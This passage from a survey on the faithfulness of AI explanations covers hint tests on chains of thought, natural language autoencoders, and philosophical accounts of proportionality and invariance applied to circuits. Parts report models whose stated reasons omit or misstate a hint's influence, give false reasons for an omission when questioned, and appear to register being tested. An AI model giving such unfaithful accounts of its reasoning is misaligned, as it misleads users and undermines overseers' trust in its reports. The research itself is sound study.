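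Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they found a clear indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. When a tag in the prompt gave the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger. A hint can therefore change an answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes to find where this happens by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning. A hint might distort how the model frames the question, affect how it weighs the evidence at the end, or add a slight bias throughout.

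A model's decision may be partly settled before it starts reasoning. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin predicted from a model's activations whether it would use a hint. Predictions made before the model had written a word were as good as those of a language model that read the full reasoning. This doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, because an outcome can be predictable in advance and still depend on the reasoning that leads to it.

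### Predicting related answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies its predictive standard to real records on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model answers a question about one record and explains its answer. A second language model, the observer, then predicts the first model's answer about a similar record that differs in at most two features. The observer does this once with the explanation and once without it.

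The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers' accuracy in predicting a model's answers rises from 80% to 86%, their error rate falls from 20% to 14%, which is a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions and five observers, explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The models included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The average gain was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Random variation in the models' answers only partly explains why the gains fell short of 100%. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, while an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%.

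About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, so its first choice didn't come from a general rule against acting.

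The average gains show that self-explanations are useful, but not that they reveal much about a model's own decision process. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. Depending on the family, explanations from other models therefore produced 88% to 95% of the gain that the model's own explanations did.

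The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. That is possible, but a model might also do better just by considering the question again. Because its weights are the same, it would tend to find the same features important the second time, even without access to how it made the first decision.

The paper also argues that hint tests will become uninformative as models stop following hints, while its own test will continue to work. Hint tests probably will become less informative, but the models in Young's 2026 study still switched to the hinted wrong option in 20% to 45% of runs. The paper's own test can also pass a false account of the process, because such an account can still predict every answer, as with the table-lookup program.

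### Omission and falsehood

Hint tests don't distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one, because they check only whether the model mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have mistaken incompleteness for unfaithfulness, since no short text can list everything that affected a prediction. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. But when they replaced the failed chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

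They also gave models more chances to mention the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model's explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, but it is weak evidence. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of attempts has about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A user normally sees one attempt, which would leave the professor out 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the figure hardly rose with more attempts for other kinds of hint, which they wouldn't expect if mentions were random. But it would also stay low if the model almost never mentioned those hints.

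An explanation can omit a cause without saying anything false, so an acknowledgement rate of 25% does not mean that 75% of explanations are false. Suppose a model gives chemical reasons for choosing B but would not have chosen it without the professor's opinion. Everything it says about chemistry may be true without explaining why it chose B. Readers will probably assume that the chemistry decided the answer, so the omission can mislead them. If the model adds that it relied only on the chemistry, the explanation is false.

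Asking about the missing item directly makes it easier to tell the difference. After inserting a reason, Hao and colleagues asked the model questions such as why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. The table shows the share of replies that acknowledged the inserted reason. The extreme reasons expressed hatred of humans, while the plausible ones were milder, such as a claim that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

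| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Many of the other replies gave a different reason, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields. But without the inserted sentence, the same models had named Einstein over 99% of the time, so a wish for variety did not normally exclude him. That wish can't explain his absence here unless the insertion changed how the model applied it. Most such replies are therefore probably false, not just incomplete.

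The exact rates are less certain. Hao and colleagues counted acknowledgements, not false statements. They counted a reply only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also seem to have asked the question after every insertion, even when the item stayed on the list and there was no omission to explain.

### Whether the cause reaches the explanation

If a model never mentions a hint, the text alone can't show whether the hint influenced the explanation. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) therefore asks researchers who claim that an explanation draws on the cause of the answer to show that changing the model's internal representation of that cause changes the explanation to match. Eftekharizadeh also requires this change to have more effect than a similar one that carries no information about the cause.

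The experiments used small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each question began with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models were asked why they had chosen it, at most 6.4% of their explanations mentioned the expert.

One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale, but copying from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they represented, so the shift is little evidence that the explanation used the copied information.

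In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that showed which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation. Removing the direction changed the explanation's next-word probabilities, but only by 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting with scrambled labels, so that the new direction no longer represented the expert's choice. Removing this direction had 61% to 76% as much effect as removing the original one. Removing a random direction with typical geometry had a smaller effect, so someone who used only that control would have accepted the original result.

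A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test under one of two interventions. But the edits along the real direction were about three to twelve times larger than those along the control directions, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments have not shown that these explanations draw on the cause, and that the cause may still affect them by an untested route. The models almost never mentioned the expert, so the cause may have had little influence on their explanations.

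The controls are valuable, but the requirement is too strong as a definition of faithfulness. The expert's opinion is in the prompt, so a model could reread it, infer that it probably mattered and correctly say so without using anything from the computation that produced the answer. An explanation could also be wrong even though the cause affected it. Evidence of a connection is more useful for deciding whether to trust explanations that nobody has checked, because a model that guesses its reasons from the prompt will do well only when the real cause is the obvious one.

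### Describing internal states in words

Anthropic researchers have also trained models to describe activations directly. Their natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, use two modified copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation from the original model in a few phrases, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original one. In three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

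*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, from October 2026, argues that this score shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Its example is a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to rebuild the activation from the first claim alone. If so, replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

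The Anthropic team's results partly support this. When they deleted claims about the input text from the descriptions, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, so a false claim could improve the score by being close to the truth. The rate of invented details also stayed level during training. None of the deleted claims were about what an activation does, so the deletions are only indirect evidence about such claims.

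In another experiment, a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the activation helps determine the rhyme. The paper is right that this evidence comes from the intervention and not from the reconstruction score, but the description was still useful because it gave the researchers a specific claim to test.

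The paper recommends reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and treating the explanatory part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. The two parts can't always be separated, since "planning to end with 'rabbit'" both identifies a state and explains what it does. An intervention may also test only part of a description. For example, descriptions of Claude as believing it is being tested become less common when researchers make the prompts more realistic, but the same would happen if the underlying state only registered artificial wording. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing a natural-sounding prompt that tells Claude it is being tested with an artificial-sounding one from a real user.

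## Proportionality: citing a cause at the right level of detail

An explanation can name a real cause of a decision but describe it too narrowly or too broadly. The X-ray network's positive label might have depended on one particular marker, on any marker from the same hospital, or on any bright shape in that corner. Removing the marker would change the label in all three cases, so that experiment can't show which description is right. Philosophers call a cause proportional when its description is no more specific or general than the effect requires. Strevens had much the same aim when he replaced a rock's exact speed with "fast enough".

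### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and no others. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo thinks it is better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. "Because it was coloured" is too broad, since she would have ignored a blue target. In Yablo's view, a proportional cause is enough to produce the effect and includes nothing that was not needed for the effect.

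Yablo also denies that the scarlet colour caused the pecking in this case. That is hard to accept as a general rule. Any lethal poison would have killed Socrates, but hemlock still caused his death. *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward's summary of his own view on the Brains Blog, gives a numerical example from the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, it would be odd to deny that this caused Y to be 6, even though Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22.

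Shapiro and Sober's *Against proportionality* (2012) also rejects the weaker idea that proportionality is a rule of good communication. They argue from the contrasts in causal claims. For example, "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet rather than blue" is true and suggests nothing about crimson.

Woodward's 2010 version has two conditions. The explanation must give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and only such information, so that every change in the cause, as described, changes the effect. An explanation that lists every shade and what Sophie does at each one meets the first condition but not the second, because changing scarlet to crimson makes no difference. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulated proportionality in response to critics. According to Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*,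 Woodward drops the second condition there because of Shapiro and Sober's example, and instead assesses an explanation by how fully it represents what the effect depends on.

By 2021 Woodward was distinguishing two faults, falsity and omission. "Because it was coloured" is false, since it implies that Sophie would peck at blue. "Because it was scarlet" omits that she pecks at other reds. Woodward treats omission as a matter of degree, so a claim can be true but not very proportional. On this view, proportionality is a feature of good explanations, not a requirement for causation.

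This seems the better view, but which fault an explanation has depends on the contrast the listener has in mind. "Because it was scarlet rather than cyan" omits something, whereas "because it was scarlet rather than any other colour" is false. Blanchard notes that Woodward takes the second to be the usual reading of "because it was scarlet". Anyone who gives a narrow explanation should therefore state the alternative.

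### A model that declines some questions

In an invented example, a language model answers questions about the usual dose of 15 medicines but declines to do so for five others, which are controlled, meaning the law restricts them because people misuse them. A user asks about medicine A, one of the five, and the model declines. The table shows how many responses each of three explanations predicts correctly when applied as a rule to all 20 medicines.

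| Explanation | All 20 medicines | Without the other four controlled ones |
|---|---|---|
| "Because it was A" | 16 of 20 | 16 of 16 |
| "Because it was controlled" | 20 of 20 | 16 of 16 |
| "Because it was a medicine" | 5 of 20 | 1 of 16 |

"Because it was A" gives the wrong prediction for the other four controlled medicines, and "because it was a medicine" gives the wrong prediction for the 15 that the model discusses freely. If the tester leaves out the other four controlled medicines, "A" and "controlled" predict the responses equally well. If the tester includes only the five controlled medicines, "controlled" and "a medicine" predict them equally well. A test therefore needs other cases with the same response to show that a cause is too specific, and cases with a different response to show that it is too general.

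Random sampling often misses the right cases. Suppose there were 1,000 medicines and still only five controlled ones. A random sample of 20 medicines other than A would miss all four other controlled ones about 92% of the time.

### Merging states that have the same effect

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, give a formal way to find the right level from data. They start with very detailed states, such as every possible image, and put two states i₁ and i₂ in the same class if and only if

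P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every outcome j

where man(i) means setting the cause to i by an intervention. Each class then counts as one value of a simpler cause. Merging two of these classes would lose information about effects, because their members have different effects. Splitting a class would add none. For Sophie the classes are red and not red, and for the model they are controlled and not controlled.

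They group outcomes in a similar way, putting two in the same group if they are equally likely under every intervention. They tried the method on 10,000 images and the simulated activity of 100 neurons. An image could contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a steady rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fell into a rhythm half the time, whatever the image. The method found the four classes of image and the four matching classes of response. Sorting the responses by appearance would have split each class in two, because of the irrelevant rhythm in the other neurons.

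The right level of detail depends on which outcomes the explanation has to distinguish. If the only outcomes are "declines" and "answers", the five controlled medicines belong in one class. If the model also recommends a helpline when it declines questions about opioids, and the explanation has to cover this, the class splits into opioids and the rest.

Exact equality is also too strict for most real models. If a model declines questions about A with probability 0.97 and questions about another controlled medicine with probability 0.96, requiring exact equality would put the two in separate classes. Chalupka and colleagues use an algorithm that merges groups with similar effects, so someone has to decide how similar the effects must be.

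The definition has a more serious problem when the detailed states are whole prompts instead of medicines. It then merges all the prompts that the model always declines, whatever they are about. The resulting explanation, "The model declined because this was a prompt of the kind it declines", predicts every response correctly but explains no more than saying that a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue".

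### Which variables to allow

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account has this difficulty in general, because it allows any variable with at least two values. For example, a variable could have only the values scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in the cause changes the effect, and both of Woodward's 2010 conditions hold. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is therefore as proportional as "red rather than not red".

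Adding a requirement that a good explanation cover as many possibilities as it can would favour "red", but it would favour a much worse explanation even more. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. Then "the target was red, or someone fed her, or tickled her, or stimulated her cerebellum" covers more possibilities than "red" does. Similarly, ecologists who might explain a low number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes would instead have to cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake", which gives hardly any information about what happened to these rabbits.

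Franklin-Hall also considers preferring explanations that need fewer background conditions. "Red" needs enough light, for example, while the long list needs enough light for the target, moving air for the smell of food, and so on. But one can write all these conditions into the list, and the resulting variable needs no background conditions.

Blanchard replies that Woodward's aim was to identify changes that would have altered the outcome, not to cover possibilities. "Red" gives all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan", because a cyan target is not red, and also tells us what would have happened with every other colour. The long list leaves out some of this information. It implies that Sophie would not have pecked if the target had not been red and nobody had fed, tickled or stimulated her. But it leaves open that someone was tickling her, so it doesn't imply that changing the colour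 alone would have been enough to stop her pecking.

Blanchard therefore counts wider coverage as an improvement only when the added possibilities exclude the ones already covered, as one colour excludes another. Tickling doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't exclude any colour. Blanchard also favours "red" over the long list because the list suggests that stopping a tickle might have prevented the pecking, even though nobody was tickling Sophie.

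This defence covers only single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, Blanchard thinks the long list is a perfectly good answer. Similarly, a list of every kind of prompt that a model declines may be a good answer to the question of when it declines, but a poor explanation of why it declined a particular prompt.

Blanchard's rule works for the pigeon, but it is less decisive for a language model. Suppose the model in the medicine example also declines questions about explosives, and every question has one topic. Topics then exclude one another as colours do, so the rule selects "because it was about a controlled medicine or an explosive" over "because it was about a controlled medicine". This wider description is better if one group of neurons responds to all dangerous topics. If separate circuits produce the two kinds of refusal, the wider description combines two explanations,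 only one of which applies to the question about A. A researcher can investigate this by switching off the neurons behind the refusals about medicines and seeing whether the model still declines questions about explosives.

Franklin-Hall thinks that Woodward's account needs a further limit on variables. One option is to allow only "natural" properties, but Franklin-Hall suspects that philosophers would copy their list of natural properties from the ones scientists already use. The philosopher John Campbell suggests preferring variables that people can actually manipulate. This may help explain why we describe people's behaviour in terms of beliefs and not neurons, but it gives little guidance for artificial networks, because a researcher can set any activation to any value.

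### Choosing the level for a listener

Harding and colleagues derive the preference for "red" from what a listener needs. In their version of the example, Alice explains the pecking to Bob, who wants to buy targets to show off the pigeon's abilities. The targets come in scarlet, crimson and blue. Bob knows that scarlet works but not whether crimson or blue does, which leaves four possibilities. He succeeds only if he buys exactly the colours that work, which are scarlet and crimson.

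If Bob considers the four possibilities equally likely, he has a 25% chance of buying the right targets without an explanation. If Alice says "because it was red", he works out that crimson must work too and that blue doesn't, since she would otherwise have said "because it was coloured", so he buys the right targets. If she says "because it was scarlet", he assumes that she would have said "red" if crimson worked, so he buys only scarlet and fails.

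Harding and colleagues measure an explanation by how much it improves the listener's results. In this case "red" scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and "scarlet" scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so a true explanation at the wrong level of detail leaves Bob worse off than no explanation would. Bob's inference also depends on which alternatives are easy to say. If Alice would avoid saying "scarlet or blue" because it is too awkward, Bob can no longer infer from "scarlet" that blue doesn't work.

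This account explains why the right level varies between listeners. If Bob could buy only scarlet targets, he would lose nothing by hearing "scarlet". Alice already knows exactly what makes the pigeon peck and only has to choose her words. People who explain neural networks, however, usually have to find out what the network responds to first, and they may not know who will rely on the explanation later.

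### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, look for explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They were responding partly to a case in which two teams studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that contradicted each other. Three of their virtues bear on the level of detail:

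- Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was meant to explain.
- Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description or a short program.
- Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had when they proposed it.

Suppose each explanation in the medicine example gives a probability of 0.9 to the response it predicts and 0.1 to the other. "Controlled" then gives the 20 observed responses a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. "A" gives them 0.9¹⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.002%, because it predicts the wrong response for four medicines.

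A bare list of all 20 responses can be as accurate as "controlled", but it is less simple because it is longer, and less fruitful because it gives no prediction about a twenty-first medicine. The list might still be more faithful. If the model has memorised five names, it will answer a question about a medicine that the government restricts next year, and the explanation "because it was controlled" will turn out to be false. Simplicity is a reason to try "controlled" first, but only a new case can show whether the model uses that category.

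Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary, which means that no small edit would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. What counts as a small edit depends on the language. Changing "A" to "controlled" replaces one word, but someone without a word for controlled medicines would have to add four names to make the same change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and they recommend that researchers define simplicity more clearly.

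### Description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, put accuracy and simplicity on a single scale, measured in bits:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are what we must add to the explanation to recover the model's behaviour, so a less faithful explanation needs more of them. In the medicine example, a rough count gives one unit to each rule or listed response and one to each exception.

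| Explanation | Length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because it was A" | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| "Because it was controlled" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Because it was a medicine" | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| List of all 20 responses | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The total penalises a cause that is too specific, a cause that is too general, and a list with needless detail. But the count applies only to a listener who knows which medicines are controlled. A listener who doesn't would need all five names, for a total of 5, the same total as "because it was A" with its four exceptions, which conveys the same information. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals and background.

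However, they set a minimum for faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it, rather than minimising the total. If the minimum in the medicine example were 80% of responses, "because it was A" would pass with 16 out of 20. It is as short as "because it was controlled", so this rule would give no reason to prefer the better explanation. The risk is greatest for rare behaviours, since an explanation that names one instance will be right about nearly all the other cases.

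Their safeguard against overly general descriptions is stronger. They point out that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial, so they require each component's description to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does, within a chosen margin of error. The proposal is so far mathematical, and they leave efficient ways of measuring both quantities in real networks to later work.

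### What current faithfulness tests penalise

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words an explanation selects. Highlighting the name of medicine A therefore gets the same scores whether readers take it to mean A in particular, a controlled medicine or any medicine. These measures also don't penalize selecting too many words. Highlighting the whole question gives perfect sufficiency, because keeping the selected words leaves the model's score unchanged, and usually gives high comprehensiveness, because removing them deletes the entire question. Testers have to limit the number of selected words separately.

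The criteria for circuits have a similar limitation, because they score a list of attention heads and not the labels that researchers give them.

Causal scrubbing does test such labels, because it swaps activations that the label treats as equivalent. Suppose one part of the model carries all the information about the medicine that affects whether the model declines. For each question, the tester replaces that part's activation with one from a random question in the same group, possibly the same question. The table shows how often the decision would stay the same, averaged over the 20 medicines.

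| What the part supposedly detects | Groups for swapping | Decision unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the medicine is A | A alone; the other 19 | 68% |
| Whether it is controlled | The 5 controlled; the other 15 | 100% |
| Whether it is a medicine | All 20 | 62.5% |
| Which of the 20 it is | Each medicine alone | 100% |

Under the hypothesis that the part detects only A, a question about another controlled medicine gets an activation that leads to a refusal only 4 times in 19. Causal scrubbing therefore penalises both the label that is too specific and the one that is too general, provided the test includes the right medicines. It doesn't penalise the needless detail in the last row, because every swap there is between questions about the same medicine.

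Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't penalise that detail either. One algorithm might identify the medicine and look it up in a list, while another checks only whether it is controlled. Both predict the same decision after any swap, so a researcher can only tell them apart by looking at another outcome, such as which medicine the model names when it declines.

When observers use an explanation to predict a model's answers to related questions, they will make mistakes if the cause it cites is too specific or too general. Here too, the related questions have to cover both other controlled medicines and uncontrolled ones. Irrelevant detail in the explanation doesn't make the observers' predictions worse unless it confuses them.

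Hint tests don't penalise an explanation for describing a cause too specifically or too generally. If a model would follow a suggestion from anyone, "I chose B because a professor suggested it" is too specific, but it still counts as a full acknowledgement of the hint. To check whether it mattered that the suggestion came from a professor, a tester would have to repeat the question with the same suggestion from a student or a stranger.

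## Invariance: whether an explanation still holds when conditions change

An explanation can describe a cause at the right level of detail and still fail when something else changes. Suppose the model in the medicine example declines English questions about controlled medicines but answers the same questions in Welsh. The explanation is then correct for English questions but leaves out the effect of language. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, treats stability as a separate feature of causal relations, alongside proportionality.

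### Two kinds of change

A causal relation is invariant if it continues to hold under interventions on its own variables, and stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Many authors use the two words interchangeably, as Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) point out in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*. In that paper, something is a background condition if the values of the cause and the effect carry no information about it. For example, "Pressing the pedal makes the car accelerate" mentions only the pedal and the acceleration, so whether the pedal is connected to the engine is a background condition.

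Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

Giving the plant a little more water tests the formula's invariance, and moving the plant to a darker room tests the formula's stability. The formula would fail if someone gave the plant a season's worth of water on the last day, but it still explains what happens under ordinary changes.

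Both properties come in degrees. Woodward, in the Brains Blog's *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, contrasts a shot through the heart, which would kill in almost any weather, with a piece of paper dropped from a tall building. The drop caused the paper to land where it did, but a slightly different wind would have carried it elsewhere. Woodward calls stable relations more "exportable" to new situations. A claim that a relation is invariant or stable is therefore incomplete unless it gives the range of conditions. Joshi and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to state which interventions a claim covers and when it should transfer.

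A relation can also hold everywhere without being invariant in this sense. The radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero throughout the universe, but Hitchcock and Woodward deny that this regularity explains anything. They require a relation to hold under at least one "testing intervention", a change to the cause that changes the effect as the relation predicts. It is not enough for the relation to hold when something unrelated changes, such as the price of tea, because almost any true generalisation does that.

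For the backup network, the statement "The network decides 'yes' whatever the input" is true without exception, but it doesn't identify anything on which the decision depends. The equation b = ReLU(1 − m) does, because it gives the backup's value for any value of m that a researcher sets. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) argues that a generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions.

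### Depth

If two relations each pass at least one testing intervention, Hitchcock and Woodward call the one with the wider range of invariance deeper. They list several ways to widen the range, and the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², gives the height in metres from which an object fell in t seconds. It fails on Mars and for heights that are large compared with the earth's radius. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they hold in both cases and also explain why the number is 4.9 on earth.

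Blanchard and his co-authors distinguish a relation's breadth, which is the range of circumstances in which it holds, from its guidance, which is how well it specifies the circumstances it needs. People often confuse the two. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" holds in exactly the same cases as "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", but a doctor can use the more specific claim to identify which patients to worry about. Adding "when the question is in English" to the explanation of the medicine model would likewise improve its guidance but not its breadth.

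An explanation's depth is also different from the number of systems it applies to. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine one neural circuit found in both snails and humans and another found in a single species of snail. The description of the first covers more animals, but both descriptions may hold under the same interventions. Similarly, finding the same circuit in ten language models doesn't show that its description holds under more interventions in any of them.

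Hitchcock and Woodward also require an explanatory relation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. This excludes formulas that agree with Galileo's law at a few chosen heights but are wrong in between. For an image, the neighbourhood might be all images with slightly different pixel values. The condition is harder to apply to prompts because there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two sentences are.

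### Where the same-or-different network breaks

The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the same-or-different task has an exact breaking point. As before, a and b are the differences within the two pairs, and an output of zero means "yes":

output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

When b is the larger difference, the expression in brackets equals 0.01b − 1.99a, which is positive only if b is more than 199 times a. The algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results should output "yes" for every input in the table, because the two items in each pair always differ.

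| Input | a | b | Output | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 199, 0) | 1 | 199 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 200, 0) | 1 | 200 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 300, 0) | 1 | 300 | 1.01 | no |

For the last row, the calculation is 299 − 0.99 × 301 = 1.01. Large numbers alone don't cause the failure, since the network gives the right answer for (1000, 0, 900, 0) and the wrong one for (0.001, 0, 1, 0).

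Another explanation, which covers every input, is that the network outputs "no" when the larger difference is more than 199 times the smaller. If only one pair matches, its difference is 0, and the other difference is more than 199 times that. If every input is a whole number from 0 to 199 and neither pair matches, both differences are between 1 and 199, so the larger is never more than 199 times the smaller. The ratio rule and the original algorithm therefore always give the same answer on these inputs.

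The ratio rule is deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because it shows what the success of the simpler algorithm depends on, as Newton's laws do for Galileo's. If the weight 0.99 is replaced by a variable, w, the breaking point is (1 + w)/(1 − w), which is 19 when w is 0.9 and 1,999 when w is 0.999. When w is 1, the network outputs "yes" for everything. No value of w makes the simpler algorithm correct for all numbers.

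The original explanation was true of inputs that are 0 or 1, including its claims about the intermediate steps, but it would be false as a claim about all numbers. If the person who gave it stated the range, it seems fairer to call it limited in range than false. Part of it still holds on inputs where the explanation as a whole fails. On (1, 0, 300, 0), the first-layer neurons still correctly indicate that both pairs differ, and only the later comparison goes wrong. By contrast, the claim that the table-lookup program multiplies by repeated addition would be false over any stated range.

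### Finding the same circuit again

Researchers change the data to test whether a language model's circuit still holds, because nobody can derive where it stops holding in a few lines of algebra. The first difficulty is that the search may return a different circuit when the data changes.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how often this happens. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. Their search method estimates how much each connection matters on each prompt, averages the estimates, and keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. If two circuits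 have 100 connections each and share 72, the overlap is 72/128, or about 0.56.

| What changed | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the examples did more damage than paraphrasing them. Méloux et al. take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the estimates for single connections. But the comparison is uneven, because they did not paraphrase the verb task and because resampling with replacement leaves out over a third of the original examples each time.

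The settings the researchers chose mattered more. On the year task, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Their overlap was 0.086, which implies that they shared just three connections. Yet the circuits' answers differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

Some of the variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the team also calculated the exact effect of each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean, so a connection can matter a great deal for one prompt and little for another. The usual approximation increased the variation, and its standard deviations often exceeded the mean.

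The team tentatively proposes an average overlap of 0.8, across at least 100 resampled datasets, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that their score treats all connections as equally important, so the most important connections could stay the same while others in the circuit change. Low overlap shows that one sample is not enough to determine which connections belong in the explanation. It doesn't show that the network's causal relations are unstable, because the network was the same throughout. High overlap doesn't prove faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would score 1.

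### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build stability into the search. They delete each example from the dataset with some probability p, run an ordinary search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, after an allowance for sampling error. They prove that its place in the circuit is then safe against any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

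r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17 and so guarantees stability against a single edit. Larger datasets allowed guarantees against up to 59 edits. The guarantee covers only which parts the method selects, so they separately tested how the circuits perform on new kinds of input. They found circuits for 100 image classes in standard ImageNet, then ran them on four collections of altered or unusual images. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-101 and its circuits, using the circuit size that did best on each collection.

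| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |

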